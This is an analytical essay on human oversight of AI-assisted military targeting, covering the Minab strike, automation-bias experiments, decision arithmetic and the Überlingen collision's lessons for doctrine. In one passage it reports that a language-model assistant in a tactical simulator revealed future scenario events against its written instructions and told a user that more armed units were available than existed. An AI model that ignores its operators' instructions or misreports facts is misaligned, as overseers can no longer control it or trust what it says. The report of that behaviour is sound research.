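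In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the American attack on an Afghan medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and a strike in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The comparison shows that US forces made deadly targeting mistakes even when they worked much more slowly. The faster process could still make such mistakes more frequent, because a platform that processes ten times as many targets can also send ten times as many bad records on to a strike. Semafor makes much the same point while arguing that AI was not at fault.

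Even a full investigation may not fill in the second row of the table. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Unless Maven's records from 28 February are better, it may be impossible to reconstruct what the system recommended about the school.

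### Human approval as a form of control

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were almost certainly speaking at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a bipartisan House body that cannot write laws. The hearing's five witnesses included researchers and advocates from the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International USA, and the commission put Abraham's article on Lavender into the record.

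Approval provides control only to the extent that reviewers are likely to reject bad targets. That depends on their time, which the Air Force experiments showed can run short very quickly, and on what they can see. Just Security doubts that someone who approves only the final output, without examining the data and assumptions behind it, has meaningful control.

In a separate criticism, Steven Feldstein, the Carnegie witness, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By late November 2026, almost nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Carrying out 13,000 strikes in a month had not ended the war, but we can't conclude from this that a slower campaign would have gone better.

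Officials had defended the faster process months before the hearing. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators "we absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the areas where AI gives an advantage. In May, Stanley told a House subcommittee that the question was no longer whether the technology works but how to extend it to more than three million users. Stanley's written statement did not mention Minab. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that a human is in the loop during strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

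Wittman may well be right that a human approves each strike, but that doesn't address the witnesses' doubt that this approval stops enough mistakes.

A better defence of speed is that the same software could improve the checks. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times, as relayed by The Decoder, that automatically checking target data against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine. This might have caught the school, because the public data would have been independent of the stale record. Summers similarly argues that Western forces cannot keep their current form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it instead of abandoning it.

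This defence depends on forces using the time they save to verify targets. In the first day over Iran, they used at least some of it to hit more targets. A better warning would not have helped at Minab if the officials who ignored the existing warnings had ignored it too.

### Time, limits and wording

The two campaigns changed different parts of the targeting sequence:

| | Israel in Gaza | United States in Iran |
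|---|---|---|
| Time for verification | About 20 seconds a name, according to one officer | Not public; officials reportedly skipped re-verification at Minab |
| Limit on civilian harm | Raised by order on 7 October 2023 | No public evidence of a change |
| Written duty to verify | Still in force, according to the military | Still in joint doctrine |

So far, then, published evidence shows the change in limits only in the Israeli case, not in the American campaign. In both cases, the written rules still required verification, but insiders say people spent less time on it or skipped it.

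By June 2026 the Trump administration had updated one American text, Directive 3000.09, which is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. A presidential memorandum also called for "maintaining rigorous oversight" of military AI without specifying by whom, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego argued that the update would increase the danger to civilians. But the directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, while Gospel, Lavender and Maven all make recommendations to people, so its wording has little bearing on the Gaza or Iran cases.

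Targeting doctrine requires verification but generally sets no minimum time for it. A reviewer who spends an hour on fresh satellite images and one who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male can both record a completed review. Someone reading the file later could not tell the two reviews apart unless it also listed how long each took and what the reviewer looked at.

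## How operators choose when the machine and the procedure disagree

An officer with 20 seconds to review a name, or a missile crew with a minute to judge a radar track, might accept a recommendation despite evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias and divide it into errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they miss something because the machine gave no alert. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a recommendation that is better than the alternative.

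An operator who accepts a machine's wrong advice isn't necessarily showing automation bias. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the operator has nothing else to go on, the best policy is to accept all its advice, even though ten in every hundred decisions will be wrong. Experiments on automation bias therefore have to give people other evidence to weigh against the advice. Most use the person's own first judgement, and hardly any use a written procedure.

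### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest military experiment of this kind, surveyed 9,000 members of the public, all adults, in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

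People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, but those rounds include ones where the advice matched their first answer. Random advice on a two-way choice should match about half the time, so people probably changed their answer in a little under half of the rounds where it differed.

Knowledge of AI had a modest effect on how often people switched their answers. Those who knew the least switched in about 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those who knew a little more and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching is not always a mistake, especially in this sample, where the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right. That is barely better than guessing, and someone that unsure has good reason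 to listen to advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the comparison group. They also switched little more than half as often, at 14 per cent against 23 per cent in the summary tables and 6.5 per cent against 11.6 per cent in the main text. The paper does not explain why the two sets of figures differ.

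What the cadets knew about the adviser's testing also affected them more than it affected the public. According to the main text, cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The public's rate hardly changed (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it about 18 per cent of the time and the cadets about 8 per cent. These estimates adjust for practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill at the task probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

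The finding on algorithm aversion is much less reliable. Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than bias. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice was given in four rounds out of nine, so about 524 of the easier rounds would have included it. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include nearly all of these, even those in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and the cadet sensibly kept it. If so, the true rate of aversion is a good deal lower.

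The comparison also can't show that military training made the difference. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were all American, while the public sample came from nine countries. The test covered only errors of commission, and wrong answers had no consequences.

### A person's own judgement or a written rule

In both aircraft studies, the advice conflicted only with the participant's own first answer. Participants had no orders on what to do if the adviser and the identification guide disagreed.

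Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people reversed their identification of simulated threats when a robot disagreed at random. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with a robot or human adviser for three months, then choose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 48 per cent changed their choice, with practically no difference between robot and human advisers. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again after receiving the opposite advice. They may have been persuaded twice, or may have taken each message as a hint about the answer their instructors wanted.

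Medicine is closer to the military problem because doctors also work from written standards. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how clinicians use information from AI, when a guideline already settled the decision, participants wanted the software to confirm it rather than offer new ideas. They were more open to help with unusual cases. This suggests that operators may side with a clear procedure they trust, but the study looked at what clinicians want from AI and didn't measure what they do when it contradicts a guideline.

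Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, did set AI advice against an established standard, but they tested the people who judge a decision afterwards. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a dose of chemotherapy. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. These were the average ratings from 1,202 members of the American public:

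| AI recommended | Doctor accepted | Doctor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| A non-standard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

A doctor who ignored both the AI and the standard when they agreed looked less reasonable, but when they conflicted, the choice between them hardly affected how reasonable the doctor looked. A group of 248 German doctors judged the conflict in much the same way. An officer who expected a similar judgment would have little reason to follow the procedure just to avoid blame. But a military board might be less forgiving, especially if the officer had broken an order.

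A procedure can also tell operators to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues warn that if an SOP demands more trust than the software's accuracy justifies, the organisation causes the resulting errors, not the operator's bias. This was part of what happened to the Patriot crews of 2003. Sometimes the instruction is sound. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, cites the US Navy's F/A-18 manual, which tells pilots to "attempt to remain out of the loop" during a catapult launch. They keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can.

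### How often the machine is right in a disagreement

Arithmetic can show what a sensible operator would do, even without an experiment on operators. Suppose the choice is to fire or hold fire, the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and someone who follows the procedure is right 80 per cent of the time. The middle column of this table shows what to expect in 100 decisions if their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. The last column, also invented, keeps both accuracy rates the same but assumes that the machine and the procedure rely on some of the same data.

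| Outcome | Independent errors | Shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the machine right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the procedure right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |

If the machine is right in 90 of 100 cases, the procedure is right in 80, and their errors are independent, the two disagree in 26 cases. The machine is right in 18 of those 26, or about 69 per cent. It is therefore wrong in a tenth of all cases, but in almost a third of the cases where the operator has to choose between it and the procedure.

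The better choice also depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose the machine says fire and the procedure says hold. Firing is wrong with a probability of 31 per cent and holding with a probability of 69 per cent, so the operator should hold fire if

0.31 × cost of wrongly firing > 0.69 × cost of wrongly holding.

Even though the machine is probably right, an operator should hold fire if wrongly firing would be more than about 2.25 times as bad as wrongly holding (0.18 ÷ 0.08). For example, an operator who thinks destroying an airliner would be three times as bad as letting an attacker through should hold fire.

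The 69 per cent figure applies to a recommendation to fire only if hostile and friendly tracks are equally common. Suppose that 100 tracks in every 1,000 are hostile, and that the machine and the procedure are as accurate with hostile tracks as with friendly ones. The machine will correctly recommend firing against the procedure for 18 of the 100 hostile tracks, and wrongly do so for 72 of the 900 friendly ones. It is then right in only 20 per cent of these disagreements, and the operator should hold unless wrongly holding would do more than four times as much harm as wrongly firing. Over Iraq in 2003, friendly flights outnumbered missiles by far more than the nine to one assumed here.

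If the machine and the procedure both depend on one faulty radar track, they will often be wrong together, as in the last column of the table. They now disagree in only 14 of the 100 cases, and the machine is right in 12 of those, or 86 per cent. With equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, the operator should follow the machine's recommendation to fire unless wrongly firing is more than six times as bad as wrongly holding fire. But agreement is now less reliable. When the errors were independent, the two were wrong in 2 of the 74 cases in which they agreed, or about 3 per cent. Now they are wrong in 8 of 86, or about 9 per cent. The procedure catches far fewer of the machine's mistakes, and a crew that relaxes when the two agree will not notice.

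None of this overrides a rule of engagement that forbids the shot.

### What time pressure does

People lean on a machine more when they are short of time, although it is less clear that they accept more of its errors.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of face photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial-recognition system, and could then change their answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. They changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of two-second trials and 14.8 per cent of ten-second trials.

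The advice raised their average accuracy from 65 to 79 per cent, but they would have reached 92.3 per cent by accepting every verdict. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because they had been told how good the system was. Even people who said they were "definitely" right were right only 74 per cent of the time. If their errors and the system's were independent, the system would be right in about 81 per cent of its disagreements with them, by the same calculation as before. The study's counts imply that they accepted its verdict in only about a quarter of the disagreements in which it was right.

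They did not reliably catch the system's mistakes either. When it was wrong, its advice cut their accuracy by 44 per cent in the two-second trials and 31 per cent in the ten-second ones. That difference could be due to chance, since the system made only two mistakes at each speed.

Experts also relied more on the machine when they were hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI advice. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The AI turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 7 per cent of cases with or without the countdown, but those wrong estimates were off by 28 percentage points with it and 19 without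 it. A test that only counted accepted errors would have missed this difference. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

Hurried people also check less. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with an automated aid searched medical X-rays less thoroughly under time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) summarises studies suggesting that hurried people stick to the machine's advice if they see it at the start, and to their own answer if they have already given one. Showing the advice first made hurried decisions faster without much loss of accuracy. But *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medicine, cites evidence that people rely on AI more when they have had little time to look at the case themselves. Crews will therefore probably agree more often with a system that displays "engage" before they have examined the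 track than with one that displays it afterwards.

Reading the advice takes time too. For *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (2025), Price, Coutino and colleagues built a language-model assistant into a simulator made by the company CAE. Ten CAE employees had to protect a site from intruders and other threats, using units such as a drone, a patrol boat and an armed response team. The assistant suggested the next step in text and answered questions. Each participant worked with and without it, at a slow pace (five threats in ten minutes) and a fast one (14 threats).

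At the fast pace, participants investigated 84 per cent of the threats without the assistant and 67 per cent with it, or about two fewer threats out of 14. They resolved about the same share either way. They probably investigated fewer because the assistant drew their attention away from the simulation. Eye tracking showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, even though they rarely asked it anything, and about a quarter less time than before watching the simulation.

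The assistant could look things up in US Army manuals, but none of the participants had any military experience, so they could hardly have noticed advice that contradicted doctrine. When asked, it sometimes revealed future events in the scenario, although Price and colleagues had given it written instructions not to. It also told one user that more armed units were available when there was only one. The study used ten novices, a simple task and a rough text interface, so it can't show that such assistants generally make people perform worse. It does show that plausible advice can take more attention than it is worth, and a better model would not fix that if people still had to read as much.

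When operators run out of time, the option preselected on the screen may determine what they do. Suppose the screen opens with "engage" already selected, and the operator finishes the required check in 60 per cent of cases. In the other 40 per cent, an operator who just presses "confirm" accepts the screen designer's choice. Patriot's automatic mode went further and fired if nobody did anything. The preselected option should therefore be the one the operator ought to choose without further evidence. If the harm from wrongly firing is too great to justify the shot at the known error rates, that option is "hold". None of the experiments described here varied a preselected option, so they can't show how strongly it would affect a trained crew.

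### Ways to catch more bad recommendations

Calling in a more senior person has the best measured support of the usual remedies, but that support is thin and comes from a simulated intensive-care ward. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 38 doctors prescribed two drugs for six patients each, before and after seeing advice they believed came from an AI. For two of the six patients, the advised doses were dangerously high or low. The doctors were under no time pressure. They said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29 per cent of the safe ones.

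The first figure rises to 92 per cent if we count doctors who asked for a senior opinion and assume the senior doctor would always have caught the error. That increase is small enough to be chance. Relying on senior opinions would also require many reviews, because junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases. A second reviewer helps most by looking at different evidence. If two reviewers each miss 17 per cent of unsafe recommendations independently, about 3 per cent will get past both. If they read the same misleading screen, the figure could be close to 17 per cent.

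The reviewer also needs enough standing for people to listen. In some trials, an experimenter playing a nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's decision about unsafe advice, but the doctor changed the dose only 5 per cent of the time. That firmness was mostly useful here, because most of the doctors had already rejected the advice. A junior operator with a valid objection might face the same resistance.

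Explanations had little effect in this experiment. The doctors looked at unsafe recommendations 37 per cent more often than at safe ones, but paid no more attention to the explanations beside them and did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor to investigate. They seem to have recognised dangerous doses from their own knowledge. Operators judging other services' weapons in the DASH experiments would have had less knowledge of their own to rely on. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that simplistic or demanding explanations can even increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

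A forced delay gives people time to check, but it may also make them reject good advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who took longer were better at rejecting wrong AI advice and worse at accepting correct advice. They chose how long to take, so a compulsory wait might have a different effect. Suppose a delay cuts the share of wrong recommendations that people accept from 40 to 20 per cent, but raises the share of correct ones they reject from 10 to 20 per cent. If the machine is right in 90 cases out of 100, the delay prevents two accepted errors and adds nine rejections of correct advice. It is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That may well be true of a planned strike on a building, but a delay could leave no time to respond to a missile that arrives in a minute.

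Practice with planted errors is the most promising of these remedies and the least tested. An instructor would slip wrong recommendations into an exercise and tell the crew afterwards which ones they had missed. The evidence for this is indirect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Planted errors would vary the aid's accuracy during exercises without making the real system worse.

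Adding too many machine mistakes to training exercises could teach crews to trust the machine too little. Suppose the machine is right 90 per cent of the time in real use but only 70 per cent of the time in the exercise, and the procedure is right 80 per cent of the time in both. Crews would learn that the machine is right in about 37 per cent of disagreements, when the true figure is 69 per cent. Instructors could avoid this by telling crews the real error rate and explaining that the exercise contains extra mistakes.

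A trial could randomly assign half of the crews to this kind of practice, then compare how often each half accepts wrong recommendations and rejects correct ones. If some test recommendations contradicted an SOP the crews had trained on, the trial would also measure how crews respond when the machine and the procedure disagree, which existing experiments leave out.

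## Air traffic collision warnings and the rule that pilots obey the machine

An airline pilot can get one order from an air traffic controller and the opposite order from a machine in the cockpit about half a minute before a possible collision. International rules now require the pilot to follow the machine. The rules were much less clear in 2002, when one crew followed the machine, the other followed the controller, and 71 people died in the collision. The evidence on this conflict is better than on any of the military cases, because investigators reconstructed the accident second by second and researchers have since measured how often pilots comply.

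### How two aircraft agree on a manoeuvre

The machine is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, calls such systems ACAS. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, and it works independently of controllers and ground radar. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German investigators' account of the 2002 collision, describes how it worked above 20,000 feet:

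1. Each aircraft's unit queries the transponders of other aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, bearing and height.
2. Every second, it recalculates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. At 48 seconds it announces "traffic, traffic", which tells the pilots to look out and get ready but not to manoeuvre.
3. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft will still pass too close, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb". The logic avoids making the two flight paths cross, so the lower aircraft normally goes down.
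4. The two units exchange the direction they have chosen through their transponders, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".
5. Each pilot has five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, and should reach 1,500 feet per minute.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and both pilots take the full five seconds to react. At 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, each can climb or descend about 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to reach that rate.

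| Pilot told to climb | Pilot told to descend | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | 750 feet |
| Descends | Descends | None |

Ignoring the advisory halves the gap between the two aircraft, and doing the opposite removes it. A pilot who disobeys may not realise this, because the cockpit display does not show what the other crew has been told to do.

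### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both.

One controller was working at two screens in Zurich while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes ahead and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. The controller in Zurich was busy with a delayed Airbus and ordered the Tupolev to descend about a minute too late to keep the required separation.

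| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller begins an order to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | "Climb, climb", just as the pilot starts down | "Descend, descend" |
| 33 | The copilot points out the climb advisory; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | The descent is beginning |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order | |
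| 22 | | "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 8 | "Increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Nobody survived. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

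The BFU thinks the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller's order to descend came seven seconds before the TCAS advisory, and the pilot was already following the order when the advisory came. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, questioned the descent twice but did not persuade the captain. The controller then made things worse by telling the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

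The controller did not know that either machine had issued an advisory. The Boeing's crew could not report theirs until 23 seconds later, because one pilot had been away from the controls and the radio frequency was busy. The controller's radar refreshed only every 12 seconds, so it did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision, and by then the controller had turned back to the Airbus.

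### Manuals that pointed both ways

The Tupolev captain broke one part of the operator's manual while following another. The manual prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory, but it also described looking out for other aircraft and carrying out controllers' instructions as the most important ways to avoid a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. Elsewhere, it listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation.

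The Boeing operator's manual was clearer. It told pilots to start the manoeuvre immediately and never to go the opposite way, though they could disregard an advisory if they had positively identified the other aircraft and clearly did not need to deviate. But Boeing's own training manual only described opposite manoeuvres as "not recommended".

ICAO's texts had a similar problem. Its operating procedures left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The warning against opposite manoeuvres was in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications, where few pilots would have looked for it. A 1998 European training leaflet told pilots to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it, but it was not legally binding on either operator. The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

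Neither crew had practised responding to a controller's order that contradicted TCAS. The Boeing pilots had trained with TCAS in a simulator, but the scenarios did not include such an order. The Tupolev pilots had studied the system and practised in a parked aircraft, because their operator's simulators did not have it.

The software also worked poorly when a crew disobeyed an advisory. It could reverse its advisories, but only if the aircraft that would now have to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. The two aircraft descended almost together and never met that condition, so TCAS continued to instruct the Tupolev to climb. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. In EUROCONTROL's simulation, it reversed the advisories and produced enough separation, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed the new advisory to climb.

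### The earlier warning over Japan

Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in much the same way. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller meant to tell a DC-10 to descend but instead told a Boeing 747, flight 907, according to the Aviation Safety Network. TCAS then advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

The 747's captain kept descending, believing that the controller had taken the DC-10 into account, according to a EUROCONTROL (2022) case study. The DC-10's crew obeyed TCAS and deployed speed brakes to descend faster. Fullbrook (2002) reports that the aircraft came within 10 metres of each other. The encounter injured 88 passengers and 12 crew on the 747, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001).

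That article, published a year before the Überlingen collision, described the contradictory orders. The international texts were still ambiguous when the Tupolev's captain had to choose. Japanese investigators asked for TCAS to take precedence, but the Überlingen collision had already happened by the time Fullbrook reported this.

### What the rule now requires

In October 2002, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory whether a contrary order came before, during or after it. Under ICAO's revised wording, pilots "shall" respond immediately by following the advisory, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, windshear or approaching ground take priority over TCAS.

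The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, which is binding, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre.

The machine has this priority only for a short time:

| Stage | Pilot | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advisory | Follows the controller | Keeps aircraft apart |
| "Traffic, traffic" | Looks out and prepares, but still follows the controller | Keeps aircraft apart |
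| Resolution advisory | Follows TCAS and reports it as soon as possible | After the report, stops trying to change the aircraft's path but may give information about traffic |
| "Clear of conflict" | Returns to the controller's clearance and reports | Takes back responsibility after acknowledging the report |

Pilots are not supposed to manoeuvre on a traffic warning alone. Drozdowski's *ACAS Bulletin 19* describes some who did, which created needless work and can even cause a loss of separation.

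Before Überlingen, ICAO had told controllers not to interfere once a pilot reported an advisory. But the rule could not help a controller who had not heard a report, and this gap remains. Pilots learn to fly the aircraft before they use the radio, so *ACAS*, a guide for controllers, lists late notification as a normal effect of an advisory. In 2004, BFU recommended that aircraft send their advisories to controllers automatically.

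### How often pilots comply

Pilots have not reliably obeyed the clearer rule. EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. The pilots had not followed 15 per cent of advisories, and 6 per cent of responses were in the opposite direction.

Compliance looks worse in radar data. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 advisories from a year of flights over the busiest part of Europe. The share that pilots followed correctly was as low as a third, depending on the type of advisory and how compliance was measured. Airline crews generally did better than cargo, military and business pilots. FlightGlobal, apparently describing an earlier edition of the study, gives an overall compliance figure of 38 per cent after eight seconds.

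That figure exaggerates the problem, because even a pilot who responds exactly as the standard expects can fail an eight-second test. The standard allows five seconds to react. Going from level flight to 1,500 feet per minute at the expected acceleration takes another 3.1 seconds, so the pilot reaches the required rate at 8.1 seconds. The radar data also came in only every four seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for reaction time and acceleration. But pilots often flew climb and descend advisories incorrectly however long the advisories lasted, so slow reactions don't explain the whole problem.

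Most pilots who disobey an advisory come to no harm. In 84 per cent of the encounters in the radar study, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so there was no second crew making a matching manoeuvre. This may help the habit of disobeying to persist, although the study did not examine pilots' reasons. But a 2015 EUROCONTROL review of 90 cases in which aircraft came too close found that in two of the seven most severe, a pilot had failed to follow an advisory and only luck prevented a collision.

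In the survey, the most common reason for not following an advisory was that the pilot could see the other aircraft (45 per cent). Seeing it may not be enough to avoid a collision. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew seem to have spotted the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but at night they could not judge its height or path. Eight seconds before impact, it still looked no wider than a pencil held at arm's length. By day, a pilot may also be looking at the wrong aircraft.

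Some pilots misunderstood the machine's instructions. Learmount describes an Airbus crew who responded to "adjust vertical speed" by climbing much faster, although that advisory always meant reducing vertical speed. The software version now mandatory in Europe uses "level off" instead.

EUROCONTROL recommends regular simulator sessions in which pilots don't know that an advisory is coming. IATA planned to add compliance figures based on the second radar method to its airline data service in 2025. The Airbus A380 and A350 can fly the manoeuvre without any action by the pilot. According to 50 Sky Shades, Airbus added this feature partly because it worried that crews would react slowly or wrongly.

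### Does the rule carry over to weapons?

BFU argues that crews should obey a TCAS advisory because they have "no better basis" for a decision. This argument is persuasive at night with 36 seconds left. It is less true of a missile crew that can call up a track's speed, as officers at one Patriot battery reportedly did in 2003 before deciding not to fire.

Obeying a false alarm also usually does far less harm in a cockpit than at a missile battery. A pilot can return to the old altitude afterwards, but a missile crew can't undo a hit. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless climb, pilots should obey even if only one advisory in 5,000 is genuine. The operator in the earlier example, for whom destroying an airliner was three times as bad as letting an attacker through, should fire only if the recommendation is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. A prompt to re-check an old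 target record, like the ones that officials reportedly ignored before the Minab strike, is much closer to a collision warning, because obeying it usually takes only time.

Everyone involved in a collision warning wants the aircraft to miss each other. But air defenders have to weigh protecting an airfield against the safety of friendly aircraft above it, so a rule that they obey the machine would also give priority to the judgment of whoever set its threat values.

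TCAS also depends on cooperation from other aircraft. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so it issues no advisory. Patriot's software treated a missing reply as one sign of an anti-radiation missile, which contributed to the loss of the British Tornado. An enemy has good reason to stay silent or send false signals, and if it knew that crews had to obey the system, it could try to trick them into shooting at the wrong aircraft.

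TCAS does one narrow job with fixed, certified logic, so EUROCONTROL could replay the Überlingen encounter and confirm that the software had worked as designed. That check would be much harder for a machine-learning system that recommends targets and that developers retrain every few months. Even if the system had worked as designed, the check would not show whether the target was worth attacking.

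These differences rule out a general duty to fire when the machine recommends it, but the coordination problem carries over. Suppose the two interceptors in the earlier weapon-assignment example are on different ships, and the software assigns one threat to each. If the second captain overrides it and also fires at the bigger threat, the expected remaining threat value rises from 5.4 to 8.9. The choice may look prudent to that captain because it makes the bigger threat less likely to survive. The other crew needs to hear about the override in time to change its own shot, and the software needs to recalculate from what the crews are actually doing.

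Anyone who can give a contrary order also needs to see the recommendation. A distant commander is in much the same position as the Zurich controller when ordering a battery to hold fire without knowing that its software has just assigned it the only shot at an incoming missile.

A force would also have to measure whether its crews follow the rule it chooses. EUROCONTROL could measure pilots' compliance because transponders automatically sent each advisory to the ground. The Patriot battalion that shot down the F/A-18 reportedly had no working data recorders, so nobody could have measured its crews' compliance in the same way.

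## Ways to revise doctrine for machine recommendations

Airline pilots are required to follow a cockpit collision warning when it conflicts with an air traffic controller's instructions. American policy requires the armed services to write doctrine for weapons that help choose targets, but leaves open what a crew should do when the software recommends something the doctrine advises against. A standard operating procedure could settle this in several ways, each giving a different person the final decision.

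### What the texts require in 2026

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs American weapons that can carry out part of an attack without an operator. Designers must let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must write doctrine and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) for each system, review them periodically and certify that operators have learned them. Combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or field, must use the weapons "in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine" and TTPs.

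Doctrine has more force here than usual because policy allows the weapon to be used only in ways consistent with it. This condition presumably covers guidance on operating the system, such as which mode to choose, rather than every tactical principle a recommendation might contradict, but the directive does not make that distinction.

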